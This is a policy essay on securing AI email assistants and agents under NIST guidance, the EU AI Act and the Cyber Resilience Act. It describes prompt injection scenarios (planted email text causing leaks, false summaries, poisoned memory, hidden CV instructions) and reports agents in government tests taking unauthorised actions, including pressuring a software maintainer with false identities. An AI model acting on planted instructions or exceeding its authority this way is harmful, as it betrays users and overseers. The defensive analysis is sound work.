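NIST has already published several documents that the law firm could use, each more specific than the last. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under this framework, the firm would make someone responsible for the assistant, work out whom it could harm, test it, and decide which risks to reduce and which to accept. The framework covers AI risks of every kind, so it does not specify which permissions to remove. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024.

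The firm could look up possible attacks in NIST's catalogue, AI 100-2, which includes an explanation of how indirect prompt injection works and what might reduce the risk. The current edition dates from March 2025, and NIST (2026) still listed it among its main AI security documents in January 2026.

The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) links AI to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing security in any organisation. A profile selects the parts of the framework that matter most for a particular purpose. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025 and asked reviewers how they would use it. In the draft, as Farmer and Abutouq explain in *Cyber AI Profiles*, NIST urges organisations to keep inventories of their models, agents, access keys and permissions, to map how data moves through their AI systems, and to put AI-specific terms in supplier contracts. An inventory would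 show the law firm which mailboxes its assistant can open. NIST was still refining the draft in working sessions with outside specialists in spring 2026 (NIST 2026).

The most specific publication is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are safeguards that an organisation can put in place and check. It is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for private companies. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them to it. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. An overlay or profile for agents was still among the commenters' most frequent requests the following March, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. *SAFE-AI*, from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, already matches threats to AI systems with controls from the catalogue.

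### An overlay for the email assistant

An overlay for the law firm's assistant might include the controls below. The names and codes come from SP 800-53, but the selection is an unofficial illustration.

| Control | How it would apply to the assistant | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | The assistant can open only the messages it has to summarise | A search through years of correspondence about the client |
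| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | The software blocks outgoing mail while a stranger's message is in the prompt | Forwarding the correspondence to an outside address |
| Boundary protection (SC-7) | The software can connect only to approved internet addresses | A leak by some route other than email |
| Information input validation (SI-10) | A filter removes invisible text and holds back suspicious messages | Crude attacks, though reworded ones may get through |
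| Account management (AC-2) | The assistant has its own account, separate from the lawyer's | Further misuse, once the firm notices and disables the account |
| Audit record generation and protection (AU-12, AU-9) | The software logs each action where the assistant cannot alter the record | Nothing directly, but the firm can find out what leaked |

The first two controls provide most of the protection, and neither depends on the model recognising the attack. If the planted text fools the model into requesting the client's correspondence, the software blocks the request because the lawyer wanted only a summary of the morning's mail. If that mail includes a message about the client and the model tries to forward it, the software blocks that too.

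The second control is the restriction the NCSC recommends, and it has the same drawback, since the assistant can no longer answer strangers on its own. The firm could instead have the lawyer approve each reply. The lawyer may well read them all if there are only three a day, but would probably approve many unread if there were three hundred. AWS and Anthropic both warn that people who have to approve too many actions start approving them without reading. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

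Some attacks would get past the whole overlay. Planted text could make the assistant write a false summary, perhaps telling the lawyer that a filing deadline had moved. None of the controls would block this, because it breaks no rule about access or sending. An attacker could also get an assistant with a memory to save misleading text and act on it much later, as Anthropic describes. By then the stranger's email would no longer be in the prompt, so a rule that applied only to the current prompt would let the message go out. The product maker would have to track where saved information came from, or keep separate tasks from sharing a memory.

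The firm also cannot apply most of these controls alone. It can decide which mailboxes to connect, but only the product maker can build software that blocks outgoing mail at the right moment. An overlay written for customers therefore achieves little unless suppliers offer the necessary settings, which is one reason the draft profile includes advice on supplier contracts.

### Incidents with and without an attacker

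The firm also needs a plan for attacks that succeed. NIST first published SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to incidents, in 2004 and completed the third revision in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that an attack on an AI system already fits the working definition of an incident that NIST shares with CISA. The stranger's theft of the client's correspondence would therefore be an incident.

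Anthropic's filing dealt with harm that nobody intended. All seven example incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker", but an agent can do damage when no one is attacking it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all those from a certain person. The user means only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. The official definition of an incident involves action "without lawful authority", yet the user gave this agent permission to delete mail. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

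The incident practices of 16 October 2026 address a serious form of this problem. They define a "control incident" as significant action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that AI agents took unauthorised action in the outside world in 10 of 122 test runs by the British government's AI Security Institute in July. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not measure how often commercial products do this.

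Many of the ten practices are ordinary security measures applied to agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice to give agents only the access they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and check that containment works before restarting them. Others are specific to AI. National Law Review notes that developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their controls. After an incident during training, the developer should recover without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it.

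In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection from control incidents a blind spot. The executive also objects that the practices are written for AI laboratories rather than for the organisations their agents affect. Four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026. About half affected outside parties, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices recommend monitoring the model, harness, host computer and network, but omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga's business gives the executive a commercial interest in the subject, but an organisation using an agent may have no access to the model's own records, and its account logs may be the best evidence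 it has.

Omitting prompt injection is easier to defend, because such an attack is already a cybersecurity incident. SecurityWeek reported that, for an exercise with more than 50 AI experts, CISA used a definition that covered threats to the confidentiality of an AI system or of information stored on it. Under the October practices, organisations should also meet their existing legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Eurasia Review adds that different causes may require different investigations. After a prompt injection, the firm has to find the planted text and block the way it came in, while after a control incident the developer has to find out why the model went beyond its task.

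This defence is sound on classification, but it depends on ordinary incident response working for prompt injection. A NIST workshop in May 2026 found that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss such attacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The law firm's monitoring could miss one because the assistant uses a valid account to send an email, which it does every day. If a client's file goes to a stranger, the firm may also not know at first whether the cause was planted text or the model's own error, and AI systems can behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an event. The staff would have to disable the assistant and preserve its logs before they could classify the incident.

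NIST plans to adapt its existing incident-response guidance to AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map, published in November 2026, sets no deadlines. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan asks the government to promote adding AI incident response to existing doctrine and best practice.

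### How voluntary guidance gains force

None of these NIST publications binds the law firm or its supplier directly. But Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect", because government purchasers, insurers and courts start to rely on them.

Purchasers have the most direct method, which is to require security measures in their contracts. A federal agency could write a NIST overlay into its contract with the maker of an email assistant. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to do something similar with its own AI security framework. Other customers may benefit too, since a maker that has built the blocking software for one large customer may find it cheaper to include it in every copy. The law firm would then get the protection without asking for it. But the maker could also sell the safer version only to government, particularly if other customers disliked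 the restrictions.

Insurers can ask about the same controls before they sell cover against cyberattacks. National Law Review expects the October definitions to influence insurance questionnaires. A firm might pay a lower premium if it says it restricts its assistant, but the insurer might refuse to pay after a leak if that claim was false. Insurers need to know which controls reduce losses to set premiums well, and they have little evidence because few attacks on AI systems have been publicly documented.

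In a negligence case, the client would have to show that the law firm or the product maker failed to take reasonable care. Official guidance published before the leak would help by showing that people in the field knew of the risk and had a precaution available. The defendant could reply that no competitor took the precaution either, but American courts do not always accept that excuse. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the industry had no general custom of supplying them.

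Guidance can also protect defendants. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against some data-breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. According to National Law Review, the October practices are likely to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. That may take a long time, because few lawsuits over poor security reach a ruling.

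As the guidance gains force, it matters more whose design it follows. Wallsten and Oh Lam use agent identity as their example. Many commenters want every agent to have its own verifiable identity, and several promoted their own systems for providing one. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. If NIST adopted one company's design, competitors would have to build around it, and that company would gain a lasting advantage. ACT, a trade association for app developers, raised a related concern that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

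Other commenters have similar interests. AWS recommends controls outside the model and sells a product that provides them. The advice may still be right, since the NCSC recommends a similar restriction and has no such product to sell. Anthropic warns that companies positioned between agents and websites could use identity standards to block agents or charge them for access. It wants open, industry-led bodies to write the standards, and cites as a model a protocol that it designed and later donated to a foundation. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think any company could currently dictate NIST's guidance, because the commenters work in many parts of the market and none dominates. They worry more about what happens after NIST makes a choice.

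A rule can avoid favouring a design by specifying only the result. TechNet points to aviation, where regulators set standards for outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. A standard for email assistants could require that text from a stranger never cause confidential mail to leave the firm. Someone would then have to test whether products met the standard. Commenters asked NIST for shared benchmarks and a public database of AI vulnerabilities, and Anthropic told it that the field has no agreed way to measure how secure an agent is. Until there is one, buyers can more easily check whether a product contains a particular component than whether it resists attack, and companies that already sell that component will benefit.

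## The view that minimum security should be required by law

The maker of an email assistant can ignore NIST's guidance, leave out the blocking software, ship sooner and charge less. Buyers and insurers may eventually press it to improve its security, but the law firm's client has no part in those negotiations. Some lawmakers and security specialists therefore want the law to set a minimum level of security that every supplier must meet before selling a product.

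### The case for a common floor

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software because, according to its preamble, products had widespread vulnerabilities and received too few updates, and users knew too little to choose secure products or use them safely. Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, had made a similar case to Congress in 2016, after attackers took over large numbers of cheap cameras and recorders and used them to knock popular websites offline. He argued that insecurity was like pollution in that the damage fell on other people, so neither the owners nor the makers of these devices had a reason to care.

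A legal minimum also stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones. In the earlier example, a secure assistant cost £60 a month to supply, but buyers who could not tell it from an insecure one would pay at most £57.50. If the law bans the insecure assistant and regulators enforce the ban, buyers know that any assistant on sale is secure. They will then pay up to £70, so the careful maker can cover its costs.

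The ban leaves some buyers worse off. A florist who would pay only £50 for a secure assistant could have bought an insecure one for a little over £40, and will now have none. A security label would leave the florist free to choose the cheaper version, but it would not protect the customers whose addresses and messages are in the florist's mailbox, who would share the risk without having chosen it.

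EU legislators have gone furthest with this idea, partly because they feared that separate national laws would split the single market. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore bars member states from adding their own security requirements as a condition of sale on the matters it covers. Governments and other buyers may still demand more for their own purchases.

The idea has supporters in Britain too. When the government asked for views in 2024 on its draft code of practice for AI security, some respondents wanted the code to be mandatory at once, but the government kept it voluntary.

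### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the AI Act's security duty for high-risk systems, which must maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" for as long as they are in use. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs.

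Machine-learning researchers and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act distinguish robustness from cybersecurity differently. In the research literature, according to Nolte and colleagues' *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a robustness failure can have a natural or an adversarial cause. If snow on a road sign misleads a car's image classifier, both researchers and lawyers would call it a robustness problem. If a prankster's stickers mislead the classifier, researchers would still call it a robustness problem, but under Article 15 of the Act it is a cybersecurity problem for the car's maker.

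The article names five things that a maker's security measures must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components that a developer uses in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws, a term the article leaves undefined

For each attack on the list, the maker may need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Prompt injection is not listed, but it arguably falls under the general duty to resist outsiders, because an outsider who plants text is exploiting a weakness in the system to change what it does.

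The word "appropriate" leaves open the hardest question, which is how often an attack may succeed. Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, and hidden text in a CV fools it 5 percent of the time. If 20 of 2,000 applicants each try this once, about one will get an undeserved ranking, and the employer might accept that. But if one determined applicant can submit 20 different versions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The program could be secure enough against the 20 applicants but not against the determined one, and the article does not specify which kind of attacker the maker should assume.

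Article 15 also provides no measure of cybersecurity. Its paragraph on benchmarks requires the Commission to encourage them for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity. Another article of the Act requires the maker to state in the instructions the level of cybersecurity it tested the system against. This would give buyers some of the information they now lack, if makers' statements are comparable.

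### How a standard would turn the duty into tests

The Commission left the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together on AI. It asked them in May 2023 to finish by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the European Union. The draft security standard is prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The maker of the CV-ranking program would first describe where employers will use it and what needs protection, such as the model and the applicants' data. It would then identify the program's vulnerabilities and the likely threats, decide which risks matter and which it will accept, and choose measures against each kind of attack. Next, it would test the program. For adversarial tests, it would select the relevant attacks, decide how much the imagined attacker knows about the model, run the tests and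 compare the results with acceptance criteria. Finally, it would document this work and what employers need to know to use the program safely.

The draft also fills a gap in Article 15 by defining both direct and indirect prompt injection and including a clause on threats to generative models. A maker that followed the draft could hardly ignore hidden text in a CV.

It is less clear how strict the tests would be. The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a pass mark for each kind of attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the maker may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The drafters also accept that nobody can eliminate every risk, and they offer no guarantee against all attacks.

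National standards bodies have been reviewing the draft since 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the two organisations save time by skipping the final vote if the review ends favourably. They would then leave the reviewers' comments for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

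Publishing a standard does not by itself give it legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must first check that the standard accurately reflects the Act, then have it cited in the Official Journal. So far the only AI Act standard to be cited is EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first of its kind. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect when the Journal cited it on 14 October, three months later. At that pace, a security standard published in January 2027 would gain legal effect in April, less than eight months before Article 15 starts to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems under the postponed timetable.

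### The duty on the most capable models

A separate part of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. The last duty mainly concerns theft, because someone who copies the model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

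The Commission has endorsed a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Developers who follow it specify which attackers their security should stop, including outside criminals and disloyal staff.

Enforcement is simpler for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

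This duty does little to protect the law firm. The developer could prevent theft of its model and still sell access to a model that follows instructions hidden in text. The theft of one client's letters is also far from a systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a weakness shared by thousands of assistants built on the same model is systemic, but it would have to show that the harm could reach that scale.

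### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products than Article 15. It applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, with or without AI. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks, design it to address them, and release it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Afterward, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. It must also check components it gets from others and report any vulnerability it finds in one to whoever makes or maintains that component.

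These duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 takes effect for stand-alone high-risk systems. If a manufacturer breaches the duties, national authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers report through a single platform, which also opened on 11 September, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.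 The report goes to the national incident response team, which shares it with its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that this duty started more than a year before the main product rules.

For an AI product, the duty depends on what its maker knows. If the maker of an email assistant had reliable evidence that a criminal's email had made the assistant leak a customer's files, the maker would have 24 hours to send the warning. But it may never get that evidence, because a successful prompt injection can look like ordinary use of the mailbox. The Copilot flaw that Aim Labs found would not have triggered the duty, because the Act exempts vulnerabilities that researchers discover in good faith. Data poisoning could count as a severe incident, because that category includes attacks on a manufacturer's development process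 that put users at greater risk.

Some products fall under both laws. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, provided its maker's declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The maker must consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in its risk assessment, so ordinary software security is not enough. The maker must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements. The 2026 amendments copied the rule for these products into the AI Act to make it easier to find, and the legislators noted that the relationship between the two laws should stay the same.

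The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. The exception is for products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as some security software. If the AI Act would let the maker assess such a product itself, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to its security.

### Where the email assistant falls

The law firm's assistant is probably not high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, but the 2026 amendments exclude AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, but not summarising and sending email. The Act's category for the administration of justice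 concerns courts and people acting for them, so a law firm's correspondence with its clients would normally fall outside it.

The result changes if the firm starts using the assistant to rank people who email job applications. Under the AI Act, a customer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the legal duties of its maker, so the law firm would have to meet Article 15 for software it did not write. The original maker must normally provide documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But under the amended Article 25, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker does not have to help if it has clearly specified, possibly in just one sentence of the terms of sale, that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Borderline cases will remain, such as an assistant that passes CVs to a separate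 ranking tool. Draft Commission guidelines on classification address interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI assistant depends on how the maker delivers it. If a firm installs the assistant as a program, the Act covers the program as a product, along with any online processing that the maker designed and the program needs to work. If the firm only visits a website, it is probably buying a cloud service. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires medium-sized and large cloud companies to manage their security risks, but it sets no product requirements for the assistant.

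| The assistant | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Handles email through a website | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply, though NIS2 may |
| Handles email as an installed program | Probably does not apply | Applies to the program and the maker's own online processing |
| Ranks job applicants, as its maker intended | Applies to the maker | Depends on how the maker delivers it |
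| Ranks job applicants, against its maker's terms | Applies to the law firm | Depends on how the maker delivers it |

The Act may not cover the language model itself. If the manufacturer sends each prompt to a separate developer's servers, that developer's service is arguably not part of the product, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer would still have to make the assistant as a whole secure, even though it can neither inspect nor change the model.

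### The United States and China

No American federal statute sets a general minimum for the security of AI products, though binding rules exist for particular buyers and sectors. The GSA's contract clause covers some federal suppliers, and since 2023 makers of internet-connected medical devices, including those that use AI, have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that the devices are reasonably secure. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased models from theft and tampering. The state can seek penalties if a developer breaks its published commitments, but the developer decides what to commit to. New York has enacted a similar law. Both laws address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and the federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws could contest them in court. A company that sells an email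 assistant to a law firm in Chicago would be subject mainly to general consumer protection and negligence law.

China has imposed a broad security duty on product suppliers for longer than the EU has. Under its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, suppliers of network products and services must act on security flaws they discover and inform users and the authorities. An email assistant would probably be covered, whether sold as a program or as an online service. Rules from 2023 add duties for companies that offer generative AI to the public, including a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and much of this regime concerns forbidden content, which a model can produce without anyone attacking it. The mandatory standard proposed for AI agents would be more relevant to the law firm's problem, because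 it would cover agents' permissions and use of tools.

### Whether an unmeasurable duty produces paperwork

Critics argue that when nobody can measure compliance, companies produce documents instead of security. Article 15 is vulnerable to this criticism. The maker of the CV-ranking program assesses its own risks, decides which to accept, chooses its own tests and, like most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems, certifies the result itself. Without an agreed measure of security, a regulator would struggle to tell a careful company from a careless one, because both could produce equally extensive documentation. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and published their analysis partly to help the people writing the Act's standards and benchmarks.

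Many requirements in a legal minimum, though, are either met or not. An official can check whether a manufacturer supplies updates, has a contact for vulnerability reports and sent its warning within 24 hours. The official could also put a test message in an assistant's inbox and see whether the software blocks outgoing mail while the model reads it. The manufacturer's files can also serve as evidence. If a client's correspondence leaks, a risk assessment that never mentioned prompt injection would strongly suggest that the manufacturer had neglected its duty.

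The objection is stronger for the CV-ranking program. The email assistant does harm by sending something, which ordinary software can block. The ranking program does harm through the ranking itself, so removing its ability to do harm would make it useless. A filter can remove invisible text, and an employer can have staff read the CVs, but otherwise security depends on how well the model resists manipulation. Tests can show how well it resists known tricks, but they may reveal little about how it would handle a new one. Article 15 applies to the ranking program, whose security is hard to measure, but probably not to the email assistant, whose most important protection a regulator could easily check.

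### Whether product rules fit models

The Cyber Resilience Act raises a different doubt because it was written mainly for conventional software. It requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, but every current language model is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. Read literally, the rule could keep every assistant built on one off the market.

The Act's definitions allow a more workable reading. A vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If an assistant cannot send mail while it reads a stranger's message, the message can still trick the model, but the stranger cannot use that weakness to steal the user's correspondence. On this reading, the general rule would require something like the NCSC's restriction without naming prompt injection. Authorities cannot confirm or reject the reading until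 they start to enforce the rule in December 2027.

Other provisions fit AI systems less well. Manufacturers should deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, but retraining a model to resist an attack can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. They must normally support a product for at least five years, while AI developers often retire a model after a year or two. The manufacturer would then have to switch to a newer model, perhaps several times, and reassess the risks each time. The Act also defines a "software bill of materials", a formal record of a product's software components. Training data is not a software component, so a complete record could leave out the part of the supply chain that a data poisoner would attack.

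The legislators tried to allow for products they had not foreseen by writing the requirements as technology-neutral goals. If a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the manufacturer can explain why and deal with the risk in another way. The preamble's two examples are limiting the product to trusted environments and informing users about the risk. The maker of the email assistant could limit it to reading messages from inside the firm. Informing users would be much cheaper, since a paragraph in the manual might be enough, but it would leave the risk with a law firm that cannot judge it and a client who will never see the manual. How much the law protects that client will depend on how often the authorities accept such a warning as sufficient.

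## The view that binding rules should wait for evidence and standards

No authority has decided whether a warning in a manual is enough, or how often attacks may succeed before a program's security is no longer "appropriate". Some trade associations and governments want such questions settled before the law binds anyone. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, told NIST's consultation on agents that new laws should address only "identified, demonstrable policy gaps". Some European governments called for a freeze on parts of the AI Act until technical standards were available, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

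Those who want binding rules to wait give four reasons. Nobody can yet measure the security of AI models well. Without good measurements, rules lead firms to spend money on the wrong controls. Compliance costs burden small firms the most. And agencies can revise guidance faster than legislatures can revise statutes.

### Measurement and misdirected money

CCIA says methods for evaluating agents are "in their infancy". Its members would have to comply with any new rule, but researchers without that interest largely agree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state's governor after he vetoed an AI safety bill, calls current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and less rigorous than those in fields with longer experience. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment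 with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. The Federal Register notice shows that NIST was still looking for ways to measure the security of agents in January 2026.

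If a 2023 law had required every email assistant to block 95 percent of the attack messages on a published list, product makers would have paid for filters and training that recognised those messages, and many would have passed. An attacker who reworded the messages could still have got through. Makers would have earned no credit in the test for preventing an assistant from sending mail while the model reads a stranger's message, a restriction the NCSC did not recommend until December 2025. By then, companies that had paid to pass the test would have had a reason to defend it.

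This is a good argument against rules that depend on a test score, but it is weaker against a rule that requires the restriction itself, which an inspector can check. Like TechNet, CCIA would prefer governments to define outcomes and leave the methods to industry. But if officials may not prescribe methods and cannot yet test outcomes, they have very little left to enforce. Yet CCIA's own filing recommends giving agents the minimum permissions they need and requiring human confirmation before consequential actions such as financial transfers, and an official could check both today.

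### Small firms and slow statutes

Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that compliance costs weigh more on smaller firms. Much of the cost of an assessment is the same however many customers a product has. If testing and documentation cost £120,000 a year, a start-up with 1,000 users pays £10 a month per user, while a company with 500,000 users pays 2 pence. The start-up may have to leave the market even if its product is more secure. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, finds that delays to European standards leave companies with uncertainty and higher compliance costs. Small companies need those standards more than large ones, which can pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means.

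However, a start-up's AI assistant can leak the same merger plans as a large company's. Legislators can also reduce the burden on small firms without postponing the duty for everyone. The EU's 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management that only the very smallest could use before. Waiting does not necessarily spare small firms the expense either, because government buyers and insurers can require them to comply with a voluntary standard.

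The case for guidance over statute rests on how quickly attacks change. The NCSC added to its May 2026 advice on agents within three months. The EU took just over eight months to change the dates in the AI Act, even though, as Pala reported, lawmakers had fast-tracked the change.

But agencies can be slow too. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026. The guidelines would have told companies whether Article 15 applied to them, and the Commission could issue them without a vote in Parliament. It still missed the deadline, for the second time, because it needed more time to deal with comments, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

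### Whether AI adds to the risk

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. If a criminal can already find a piece of information with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little risk. For AI security, the natural comparison is between an AI system and the older way of doing the same job.

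Before the law firm had an AI assistant, a stranger who wanted a client's correspondence usually had to get past a person. An assistant with a flaw like Copilot's clearly adds risk, because it removes the point at which a careful lawyer might have stopped the attack. It is harder to tell whether the CV-ranking program adds risk. Applicants were padding their CVs with keywords to get past screening software long before language models, and hidden instructions may be only a somewhat better version of the same trick. To find out, an employer would have to know how often each one works.

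The marginal-risk test helps stop legislators from writing special AI rules for old problems, but it does not settle how much security is enough. If law firms already lose too many files to phishing, an assistant that leaks no more than the staff do would pass the test, and too many files would still leak. A small added risk can also matter at scale. One extra leak per million emails would matter little to a single firm, but if assistants read a billion emails a day, it would mean a thousand extra leaks daily.

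### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues also wrote, in the January 2025 first edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

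Each side can quote the half of the dilemma that supports its position, but Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and choosing between acting and waiting requires further facts. Suppose a proposed rule would cost suppliers £20 million a year and has a one in two chance of working, in which case it would prevent £100 million of harm a year. Everyone will know in a year whether it works. Adopting it today brings an expected gain of £30 million in the first year (half of £100 million, minus £20 million). If the rule turns out not to work, suppliers keep paying £20 million a year until legislators repeal it. Because the chance of this is one in two, each extra year has an expected cost of £10 million. Acting now is therefore better if repeal would take less than three years after the first year, and waiting is better if it would take longer.

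The example also assumes that the evidence arrives on time. If nobody learns anything during the year of waiting, the delay has cost £30 million and legislators face the same choice again. So the case for waiting depends heavily on whether people gather evidence in the meantime.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the risk. Bengio and colleagues include cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks with robust evidence, although they discuss cyberattacks mainly in terms of AI as a hacking tool. Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection works, but they know much less about how often criminals succeed with it and which defences save the most money. Regulators therefore have reason to be cautious about prescribing a particular filter, but little reason to doubt that assistants need protection. Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only observed harm counts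 as evidence, pointing out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They would include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases.

Some rules can produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose more about their systems, protecting outside evaluators, and collecting reports of harm after release. CCIA warns that mandatory public disclosure could give attackers a roadmap, but reporting confidentially to an authority largely avoids that risk.

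The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, suggested to NIST two ways to learn faster, but did not ask it to delay binding rules. The first is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before wider release. The institute presents sandboxes as an answer to the "pace problem" and to rigid rules that force new products into ill-fitting categories. The second is clearer competition law, since companies that share information about attacks may fear that regulators will accuse them of collusion. Since 2014, American policy has treated sharing technical details, such as malicious web addresses, as generally lawful. The institute wants the policy to also cover patterns of indirect prompt injection and signs of data poisoning.

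### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

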